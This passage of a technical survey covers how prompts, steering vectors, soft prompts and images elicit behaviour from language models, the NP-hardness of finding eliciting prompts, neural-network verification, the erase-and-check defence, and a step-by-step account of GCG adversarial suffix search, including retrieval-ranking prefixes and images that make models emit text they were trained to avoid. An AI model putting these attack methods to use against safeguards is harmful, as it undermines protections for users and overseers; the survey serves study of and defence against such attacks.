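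Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering does. They treat the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. In transformers with smooth components this function is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, so they only need to find one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero. The result covers vectors computed as a difference of averages, and also vectors chosen to match another prompt at one position, since the activations then almost surely differ at the next.

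The tests used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the first position until one matches, then keeping that token and moving to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for even the first token when the activations were steered. Choosing the nearest token at each position mostly reproduced the original prompt, which gave the unsteered answer.

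Mishra and colleagues infer that success at steering is poor evidence of what users can bring about by typing. That caution is reasonable, but the theorem concerns only exact equality. A prompt could miss the steered activations by one part in a trillion, satisfy the theorem and still lead to the same text, because greedy decoding gives the same output over a region of activations. They leave near matches to future work. In their own experiments, prompts filled with many examples eventually produced behavior similar to steering, even though the activations moved farther from the steered ones.

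Akar looked for near matches by changing GCG's objective. The search made the activations just before the answer as close as possible, at four layers at once, to those that steering would have produced, rather than making a target string likely. With a steering vector twice as strong as in the comparison with soft prompts, the resulting 20-token suffixes produced German answers to 87% to 100% of the 30 requests, depending on which of four small models was used. In Gemma-2-2B, the suffixes reached 87%, while adding the steering vector directly at the same positions reached 90%. A single suffix trained on 20 requests produced German answers to 73% to 97% of 30 new requests, depending on the model.

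So for this behavior, a prompt can have the same effect on the output as steering without reproducing the activations exactly. But German is an easy case, and Akar cautions that the result depends heavily on the behavior.

A close match in activations doesn't guarantee the behavior either. With the stronger steering vector in Qwen3-1.7B, soft suffixes produced German in only 70% of cases, compared with 97% for token suffixes. This was partly because the model often returned nothing when given soft suffixes. Every token suffix is also a possible soft suffix, so better soft suffixes existed, but the optimizer was matching activations and wasn't directly rewarded for producing German.

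Prompts can also do things that simple steering can't. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and trains small models to imitate its effect on the activations. Common steering methods didn't match the effects of prompts, but they came closer when the strength of the added vector varied from token to token. Prompting still worked better on IFEval, a benchmark of detailed instructions, because adding a single direction couldn't represent the more complex instructions.

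### Images and other continuous inputs

In some models that read images, a separate network turns the picture into vectors and inserts them among the token embeddings. Fort points out that some document retrieval systems do the same with the passages they find, so whoever controls the documents has some control over the vectors.

A 224 by 224 pixel image with three color channels consists of 150,528 numbers, or about 1.2 million bits at the usual 8 bits each. A twenty-token prompt has about 300 bits. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images is finite, like the number of twenty-token prompts. But neighboring pixel values are almost indistinguishable, so rounding an optimized image to whole numbers changes it very little, whereas tokens have no such fine scale to round to.

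In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) computed gradients through a model's image network down to the pixels and adjusted a picture until the model produced text it was trained to avoid. This worked readily, while the text-based searches available at the time were much less reliable. The difference needn't mean that images make a model less safe in some deeper way, because the image search could adjust its input smoothly, unlike the text searches.

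Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem doesn't automatically extend to such models, because it requires every input vector to be freely chosen. The image network can produce only some vectors, and the image has to come before the answer.

### Continuous attacks in training

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for inputs that elicit an unwanted output and train the model to respond better to them. Searching over tokens at every training step takes a great deal of computation, so developers can instead take a few gradient steps on the input vectors, which requires little. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained models against small shifts of the token embeddings and found that the models also became more resistant to searches over real tokens.

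Training a model to withstand soft prompts doesn't guarantee that it will withstand token prompts. Token prompts are a subset of soft prompts, so a model that withstood every soft prompt would withstand every token prompt. But the training covers only vectors close to the embeddings of its example texts, and swapping one token for another can move the input much farther. Protection against text doesn't imply protection against vectors either. Mishra and colleagues tested a model whose training had included shifts of its internal activations, and it resisted the one text-based method they tried but not steering.

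## Why finding a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case

Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether an eliciting prompt exists is NP-complete, which means that the problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. This is a stronger reason to expect difficulty than the huge number of possible token prompts, which doesn't by itself make a search hard. For example, twenty names have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but a computer can alphabetize them almost instantly.

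### The decision problem

An instance of the problem consists of:

- a transformer F, with its vocabulary and all its weights
- a task, which is a list of N queries x₁, …, x_N with a desired answer yᵢ for each
- a limit α on the loss
- two positive numbers c and d, which limit the prompt's length

The question is whether any token prompt P of at most c · Lᵈ tokens, where L is the length of the longest answer, satisfies

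(1/N) · Σ −ln p(yᵢ | P, xᵢ) ≤ α

The same prompt goes in front of every query, and the probability of an answer includes the token that ends it.

The problem is in NP because we can check a proposed prompt by running the transformer on each query and answer. Without the length limit, the shortest working prompt might be exponentially long, and even reading it would take too much time.

### A reduction with three variables

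To prove that the problem is also at least as hard as everything else in NP, Yu and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins up to three conditions with "or", and each condition states that some variable is true or false. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The proof uses a reduction, which efficiently translates every such formula into a prompt problem with the same answer.

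Here is a small example of such a translation, simpler than the published one. The formula has variables A, B and C and three clauses:

1. A or B or C
2. not A or not B
3. A or not C

The vocabulary has a token for each variable, a question mark, "yes" and "no". The query is the question mark, the desired answer is "yes", and the prompt may have up to three tokens. A variable counts as true if its token occurs in the prompt and as false if it doesn't. The network works as follows (the example leaves out the token that ends the answer):

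1. An attention layer gives every token equal weight, so its result contains each token's share of the input. The input has at most four tokens, so any token that occurs has a share of at least 1/4.
2. A feed-forward layer computes a = min(1, 4 × the share of A), and b and c in the same way. Each is 1 if the token occurs and 0 otherwise.
3. A second feed-forward layer computes v₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b − c), v₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) and v₃ = max(0, c − a). Each is 1 if the corresponding clause fails and 0 if it holds.
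4. The output layer gives "yes" a score of 5 − 10 · (v₁ + v₂ + v₃), "no" a score of 0, and every other token a score so low that its probability is negligible.

| Variable tokens in the prompt | Clause that fails | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.7% |
| A | none | 99.3% |
| B | none | 99.3% |
| C | 3 | 0.7% |
| A, B | 2 | 0.7% |
| A, C | none | 99.3% |
| B, C | 3 | 0.7% |
| A, B, C | 2 | 0.7% |

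Anyone can solve this example by trying all eight combinations. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, but translating the formula into a network is still easy, because each extra variable or clause adds only a few weights to each layer. An efficient way to decide, for every network of this kind, whether some prompt elicits "yes" would therefore also be an efficient way to solve 3-SAT. Similar encodings show that verifying properties of simple feed-forward networks is NP-hard.

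### The published construction

Yu and colleagues use one token for each of the N variables and one for each of the M clauses, but no "yes" token. The query is the first clause's token, and the answer is the remaining clause tokens in order, followed by the end token. After a clause's token, the next token in the answer is probable only if that clause holds. The transformer therefore produces the whole answer with high probability only if the prompt encodes an assignment that satisfies every clause.

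As in the small example, one attention layer measures each token's share of the input. A share of at least 1/N counts as true, and a share close to zero counts as false. The prompt encodes an assignment by repeating each true variable's token 3M times, so that the clause tokens that follow barely lower its share. If every variable is true, all the shares fall slightly below 1/N, so the reduction tests the all-true and all-false assignments separately.

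The loss limit is ln 2, so the whole answer must have a probability of at least one half. If a clause fails, N + 1 or more other tokens score at least as high as the correct token, whose probability is therefore at most 1/(N + 2).

Parts of the printed proof need repair. Its attention weights favor copies of the last token instead of averaging evenly. The penalty that keeps the clause tokens in order is too weak to suppress some wrong tokens, and it also lowers the score of the right one. Equal attention weights, a larger penalty and more copies of each variable token fix these errors. The prompt's length stays polynomial, so the theorem still holds.

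### One answer, the best prompt and greedy decoding

Both constructions use only one query and one answer, a case Yu and colleagues state separately as Corollary 4.3, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to make one prompt work for many queries. It also differs from the counting limit, which makes some targets unreachable. Here a prompt may well exist, but it is hard to determine whether one does.

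Corollary 4.5 shows that finding the prompt with the lowest loss within the length limit is NP-hard, because comparing that prompt's loss with α answers the yes-or-no question. Proposition 4.6 replaces the loss limit with greedy decoding. Deciding whether some prompt makes the transformer produce exactly the desired answers is still NP-complete. In the small example, "yes" scores higher than "no" exactly when all three clauses hold, so the two definitions of success agree.

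### Text prefixes and subset sums

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) prove a related hardness result for systems that retrieve documents. In these systems, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the system picks the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The result is about deciding whether any prefix of at most n tokens raises a document's similarity to a given query above a threshold. The goal is a similarity score rather than a particular output from a language model, but the searcher faces the same kind of choice among token combinations.

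The proof starts from subset sum, another NP-complete problem. Given some positive whole numbers and a target s, it asks whether any of the numbers add up to exactly s. Chang and colleagues assume an embedding model that simply adds up the vectors of a text's tokens. Each number aᵢ becomes a token with the vector (aᵢ, 0), the document has the vector (0, s) and the query has the vector (s, s). A prefix whose numbers add up to u moves the document to (u, s), which gives a similarity of

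(u + s) / (√2 · √(u² + s²))

The similarity equals 1 if u = s. If u differs from s by at least 1, the similarity is at most 1 − 1/(20s²), and the proof uses this value as the threshold. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the tokens for 3 and 8 together give a similarity of 1. The closest other sum, 13, gives 0.9965, which is below the threshold of 0.9996.

The printed proof doesn't allow for prefixes that repeat a token. For example, no subset of 4 and 7 adds up to 8, but a prefix can reach 8 by using the token for 4 twice. Adding digits to each number to identify its token can fix this, because repeating a token then gives the wrong total.

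A more serious limitation is that the hard instances need huge numbers. When the target s is small, keeping a table of the totals reachable so far solves the problem quickly, in about 50 million steps for 50,000 tokens and a target of 1,000. But the proof's hard instances can't arise in 32-bit numbers, a common format for embeddings, because once s exceeds about 900, the threshold is too close to 1 for that format to represent the difference.

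The practical goal is also much less demanding. Chang and colleagues searched for a prefix that only had to place a document among the five most similar to a query. Averaged over eleven document collections, the search succeeded for 28.4% of queries when the prefix had three tokens. The rate rose to 63.0% with five tokens and 94.1% with ten. By default, each search could evaluate up to 150,000 prefixes, a tiny fraction of those possible. With three tokens, the success rate ranged from 0.4% to 94% across collections, so the difficulty depended heavily on the documents and queries.

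The problem is easy even in theory when a prefix's score is a sum of separate contributions from each position, because a searcher can then choose the best token for each position independently. The mathematical guarantee Chang and colleagues give for their search assumes a score of this kind.

### From constructed networks to trained ones

Both proofs use transformers whose weights were chosen for the proof, so they prove nothing about trained models, even those capable of the same computation. For example, suppose someone gives a chatbot a 3-SAT formula and looks for a prompt that makes it answer that the formula is satisfied. If the chatbot checks formulas reliably, a satisfying assignment would work, but finding one may be hard. They could instead just tell the chatbot to answer "yes". This wouldn't work on the constructed transformers, which respond only to the encoded assignment.

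The theorem also covers a family of transformers, with a new one for each formula. It doesn't rule out a fast method for one model, or for most models. SAT itself is often easier than its worst case. Engineers routinely use software that solves formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, though no known algorithm is fast on every formula.

In Yu and colleagues' construction, accepting a good-enough prompt instead of the best one doesn't make the search easier in the worst case. They caution that their optimization results apply strictly to global optima, whereas most gradient-based methods reach only a local one. But for a formula with 20 variables and 90 clauses, the best prompt gives the answer a probability very close to 1 if the formula can be satisfied, and at most 1/22 if it can't. Since 5% is more than 1/22, a method that always reached 5% whenever near certainty was possible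 would still solve 3-SAT.

That gap exists because a single failed clause makes the whole answer wrong. If the target gave separate credit for each clause, a high score would be easier to get. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of such clauses on average. Whether good-enough prompts are easier to find therefore depends on how the model's output changes when a prompt is partly right.

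### What an average-case result would need

Proving that prompts are typically hard to find would first require defining a random procedure that generates the models and targets. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) offers a template for classifiers. A challenger samples data and trains a model on it, and an attacker with limited computing power then looks for an input that makes the model err. For prompts, the challenger would also have to draw a target. The proof would have to show that an eliciting prompt usually exists and that every efficient algorithm still fails on most draws.

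One way to guarantee that a prompt exists is to draw a secret prompt, run the model on it and reveal only the output. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses a definition of a one-way function with this setup. For a chatbot, the rules would also have to exclude prompts that ask the model to repeat the output.

P ≠ NP may not be enough, so the proof would also need a stronger assumption. Cryptographers often assume that lattice problems are hard. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and the task is to find unusually short vectors in it. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, show how the worst-case hardness of such a problem can imply that another problem is hard on random instances.

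Their problem resembles a search for an input to a one-layer network with random weights. Given a random matrix with n rows and m columns, the searcher must choose +1 or −1 for each of the m inputs so that all n outputs are close to zero. Measured relative to √m and up to constant factors, suitable inputs exist with outputs as small as 2^(−m/n), but the best efficient algorithms known reach only about √(n/m). If m is 100 times n, that is the difference between about 10⁻³⁰ and 0.1. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better, if approximating lattice problems is hard in the worst case. The reduction has four main steps:

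1. Start with any lattice, however unusual, and draw m random vectors from a wide bell curve.
2. Express each vector as a combination of the lattice's given vectors and keep only the fractional parts of the coefficients. If the bell curve is wide enough, the result looks uniformly random whatever the lattice was.
3. Pass this random matrix to the supposed solver, which returns a choice of signs.
4. Add up the original random vectors with those signs and subtract a small correction. The result is a short vector in the lattice.

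The solver receives an ordinary random matrix, but its answer helps solve the lattice problem that the matrix came from. An efficient solver that worked on even a modest share of random matrices could therefore be used to solve the problem on every lattice.

With a single row, the task becomes number partitioning, a problem related to subset sum in which the searcher puts a plus or minus sign before each number to bring the total close to zero. The best efficient method known repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. For 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, it reaches a total of 2, although 8 + 7 − 6 − 5 − 4 is 0. Under a stronger lattice assumption, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that this method is nearly the best possible for random numbers.

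### The nearest results for networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of hardness to trained networks. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays frozen during training. The later layers may learn, as long as they neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Such a network has pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find one. Because the later layers don't shrink differences too much, any such pair must also have almost identical first-layer outputs, and finding such a pair is a lattice problem assumed to be hard.

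The theorem concerns collisions, but a standard argument extends it to finding an input that produces a specified output. Suppose an efficient method could do this when outputs are rounded so that many inputs share each one. Someone could then pick a random input, compute its rounded output and use the method to find an input that matches. This input would usually differ from the original, so the two would form a collision.

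Random weights don't always make collisions hard to find. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) proposes random single-layer networks as candidates for collision-resistant functions. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds collisions efficiently for some settings of these networks. It also proves a lower bound for a variant with a different output function, but only against online algorithms, which fix their choices as they go.

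No average-case hardness theorem appears to exist for token prompts in trained language models. Language models train their embeddings instead of freezing a random first layer, and their later layers need not preserve differences between inputs. Collisions in their text output are easy to find, since two wordings of a simple question often get the same answer. A lattice-based proof would require encoding an arbitrary lattice problem as a model that ordinary training could have produced, and nobody has a mathematical description of trained weights precise enough for that.

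## Proving that no input produces a behavior

Verification has to account for every permitted input, whereas a search for an eliciting prompt can stop at the first success. Most verification methods come from work on small networks that classify images or advise aircraft. These networks take lists of numbers as input rather than tokens. A typical question is whether any slight change to a given photo makes the network name the wrong object. A changed photo that does this is called a counterexample, and it corresponds to an eliciting prompt.

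A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input produces the behavior. It is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether one exists.

### Bounds and case splitting

Many networks consist of weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit that computes this function is on if z is positive and off otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

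f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 2, and the task is to prove that the output is never 1.5. The cheapest method tracks the smallest and largest value that each part could have:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These interval bounds are correct but too loose to rule out 1.5, even though the true range is 0 to 1. The upper bound of 2 combines a value the first unit takes only at x = 2 with a value the second takes only when x is at most 1.

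Splitting the problem at x = 1 fixes this. Below 1, the second unit is off and f(x) = x. Above 1, both units are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so it is never 1.5. The proof depends on simplifying the formula in each case, because plain interval arithmetic on the upper half would still give a range of 0 to 2, which includes 1.5.

Only the second unit needed a split, because the first is never off between 0 and 2. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts units into those that are always on, always off or undecided. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. All 2ⁿ occur if, for example, the network has n inputs between −1 and 1 and each feeds its own unit. With 300 undecided units, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, slightly more than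 the number of twenty-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000.

Networks with few inputs have far fewer cases to check. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. With five inputs, 300 such boundaries create at most about 20 billion regions, which later layers can divide further.

A verifier can also avoid splits by using better bounds. For an undecided unit whose input z ranges from l to u, Weng and colleagues place ReLU(z) between two parallel lines:

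u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

In the example, the second unit has l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between (x − 1)/2 and x/2. Then f(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, which tightens the bounds on its range from [−1, 2] to [0, 1.5] without any split. These bounds don't exclude 1.5, but a different lower line, ReLU(z) ≥ z, gives f(x) ≤ 1. Since the best line depends on the question, some verifiers adjust their lines by gradient ascent and split only where the bounds remain too loose.

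*Reluplex*, the method of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), postpones splits in another way. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how the method gives every unit a provisional value, even if some values break the ReLU rule, and then repairs the violations one at a time. When it splits, it creates one subproblem with the unit on and one with it off. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the worst case is still exponential, but Katz and colleagues found that many units never needed a split.

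### How hard verification is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. More precisely, it is NP-complete to decide whether a counterexample exists, given linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. As with prompts, there is no known short certificate, in general, that no counterexample exists.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can guess a counterexample and check it, but they hadn't shown that some counterexample has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are on, which turns the network into a linear formula. An efficient algorithm can then find a suitable input of limited length. They also corrected the translation from 3-SAT, which had allowed inputs between 0 and 1 that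 didn't correspond to any assignment of true and false.

The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard if every weight and bias must be zero, a single fixed positive value or a single fixed negative value. The problem can be solved efficiently if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, because this also limits the number of cases.

Approximating the answer is also hard. Suppose the smallest change that makes a classifier err has size r₀, and a verifier proves that all changes smaller than r are harmless. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio r₀/r below about ln n for networks with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, but the theorem describes how the ratio grows with n and doesn't fix its value for any particular network size. It also applies only when the size of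 a change is measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to each input. In tests on small networks, their bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact value and took less than a ten-thousandth of Reluplex's time.

For transformers, the answer depends on the length of the input and the precision of the arithmetic. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder accepts any text. An encoder is a transformer that reads a text, and the encoders in this paper either accept or reject it.

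| Text length | Precision | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with n written as n marks | Any computable arithmetic | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with n written in binary | Any computable arithmetic | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

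The question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every encoder. Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability by encoding a tiling puzzle with no size limit, so that the encoder accepts exactly the texts that describe a solution. The encoder must distinguish the positions in an arbitrarily long text. If each number is stored in a fixed number of bits b, it can take only 2ᵇ values, so the information about positions must eventually repeat, which makes the question decidable.

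NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking a certificate may take exponential time. It provably contains problems outside P, so the two NEXPTIME results rule out an efficient algorithm even if P = NP. Writing the length limit in binary raises the complexity so much because a 40-digit binary number can set a limit of about a trillion tokens.

Deployed language models use a fixed number of bits and accept prompts of limited length, so the undecidability results don't apply to them. The NP-complete case is the closest match, and it agrees with Yu and colleagues' result that deciding whether a prompt exists is NP-complete. The hardness results for the bounded cases assume that the permitted encoders include those built for the tiling proof, which use hardmax attention. Like Yu and colleagues' result, they rely on constructed transformers, so they don't establish how hard the problem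 is for a particular trained model.

### What current tools can prove

Research teams compare their verifiers at the annual competition VNN-COMP. The latest round took place in Lisbon (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the previous round, the organizers ran seven tools on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). That round's winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases when the bounds aren't tight enough.

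The tools have become much better at handling small networks. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of these problems originally took days or never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems in this set with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools also solved all 100 problems made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, despite the worst-case proof.

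The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. It did worse on two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, where it had to determine whether changing each color value by at most 1/255 could alter the classification of a 32 by 32 pixel image.

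The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, made these models shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation. They left out nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, along with those that a basic method could already verify. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining 200 cases within 100 seconds each, but found neither a proof nor a counterexample in the other 75. The next best tool proved 83. The success rate on this set understates how often verification would succeed on all images, because it excluded the easily verified images.

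A language model with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers. The permitted inputs are also much more varied, since a claim about all twenty-token prompts covers unrelated texts as well as small changes to one text. The output condition can be hard to state too. A proof about one exact string under greedy decoding only has to show that, for every prompt, at least one of the string's tokens is less likely than some other token at that position, but a proof about a behavior described in ordinary language has to cover every response that a judge would accept as showing it.

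Reported proofs can also be wrong. In one set of 50 problems, the designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search. α,β-CROWN found them all, but NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the competition, wrongly reported proofs for 12 of these problems, and another tool did so for 18. Rounding errors also made some counterexamples work on one processor but not on another. The organizers require tools to supply their counterexamples and name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

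### Why attention is difficult to bound

In a ReLU network, splitting eventually ends because the network is linear once every unit is known to be on or off. But attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, and their product may not be linear on any interval, however short.

The largest value of x · (1 − x) for x between 0 and 1 is 0.25, but interval bounds give an upper bound of 1. Cutting the range into halves lowers that bound to 0.5, and cutting it into quarters lowers it to 0.375. Proving in this way that the product never reaches 0.26 takes more than 50 equal pieces. Ten inputs cut into 50 pieces each would give about 10¹⁷ combinations to check. Linear bounds are tighter and need fewer pieces, but the number of combinations still multiplies with each input that has to be split.

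Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, causes a similar loss of precision. It gives a token with score s the weight eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all tokens, so the weights always add up to 1. If there are two tokens and each score can be anywhere between 0 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens also carry the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but bounding the two weights separately gives a range of about 0.54 to 1.46. The next layer has to start from this range, and the extra width can grow from layer to layer.

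The methods above work on continuous regions, but a region large enough to contain all token embeddings also contains soft prompts. Given how much output Fort could control with soft prompts, a proof over the whole region would often be impossible because some soft prompt elicits the target, even if no token prompt does.

### Certificates for limited changes to a text

Proofs about text are more feasible when the permitted changes are small. One approach only allows replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list. If each of twenty words has five listed synonyms, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions of the text. A verifier can enclose the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box and compute bounds for all versions at once. The certificate doesn't cover unlisted synonyms or extra words. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023)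 mentions a method of this type for text classifiers, by Ye and colleagues. The paper argues that such methods don't help against long added suffixes because they rely on changes being small.

The VNN-COMP problem set safeNLP extends the idea to whole sentences. It starts from variants of a sentence with changed characters, changed words or a different phrasing. A language model turns each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. The task is to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same label to everything inside the smallest box around these points. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples.

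The proofs cover the small classifier but not the much larger model that produces its input. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it might not correspond to any sentence. The same problems show the risk of treating a failed search as a proof. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and refines the most promising ones, reported no counterexample for 795 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all but 433 problems, so at least 362 of SobolBox's reports were wrong.

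Kumar and colleagues avoid analyzing the network's internals. Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe and protects it against added tokens. For suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

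One procedure runs a filter on the full prompt and on each version made by removing 1 to d tokens from the end, then flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If someone adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a prompt that the filter flags, one of these versions is the original prompt, so the procedure flags the longer prompt too. With d = 20, this takes 21 runs of the filter and covers all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, regardless of how someone searches for them.

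The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful prompts, so measuring it doesn't require any attacks. Kumar and colleagues obtained 92% on 520 prompts by prompting Llama 2 to act as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. The certificate doesn't cover longer suffixes or a reworded request that the filter misses. It also doesn't prove anything about the outputs of the language model behind the filter, so a prompt that looks harmless could still elicit a prohibited response.

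A filter that flagged everything would have a certified rate of 100%, so false alarms matter too. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, the procedure correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Each additional check can raise a false alarm, and Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the procedure had to test more versions.

The cost depends heavily on where the added tokens may be. For an input of 40 tokens, of which up to 20 may be additions, the procedure needs the following numbers of checks:

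| Position of the added tokens | Growth for input length n | Checks for 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n · d | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | about 620 billion |

With DistilBERT on one A100 GPU, processing a safe prompt took 0.3 seconds when the procedure allowed for one added block of up to 30 tokens. When the added tokens could be scattered through the prompt, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

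Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This still caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG-optimized suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. But the random sample can miss the one version that equals the original prompt, so this faster procedure has no certificate, and its detection rate could be lower against suffixes found by another method.

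## How gradient-guided suffix search works and what it costs

A searcher, unlike a verifier, can ignore almost all permitted prompts if it can tell which are promising. In suffix search, the searcher keeps a request fixed and changes a short run of tokens after it until the target string becomes likely. The request might be "Tell me about the weather" and the target "The harbor opens at nine." With white-box access, the searcher can use gradients to choose which changes to try.

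### From HotFlip to GCG

Swapping one token for another moves the input from the old token's embedding to the new one's. HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, estimates the effect on the loss from the gradient g at the old embedding:

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A single gradient computation can score every possible swap at every position. Outside prompting, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the formula to a model's written reasoning to find the swaps that would most hinder another model from learning from the text.

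HotFlip tests only one replacement per step, as *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out, so a bad estimate leads directly to a bad swap. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used gradient-guided search to build universal triggers, short token sequences that disrupt a model's output on many inputs. Despite the name, nobody had planted these triggers in the model. AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) picks one position at each step and tests a batch of promising tokens there.

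Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) differs from AutoPrompt mainly in considering every position at each step. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) call GCG a simple extension of AutoPrompt, but it performed far better than AutoPrompt in their tests.

### One step of GCG

GCG starts from a suffix of arbitrary tokens and tries to lower the target loss, −ln p(target | request, suffix). Each step works as follows:

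1. Write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that is 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the list. The gradient's entry for token v is e_v · g.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Draw B swaps at random. For each one, pick a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
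4. Run the model on the request, the changed suffix and the target to get the exact loss for each of the B candidates.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The entry e_v · g differs from HotFlip's estimate only by e_old · g, which is the same for every token at a given position, so both rank the tokens in the same order.

Under these rules, the best candidate replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, which may help the search escape a local minimum. Accepting a higher loss does no harm as long as the searcher saves the best suffix found so far.

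### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

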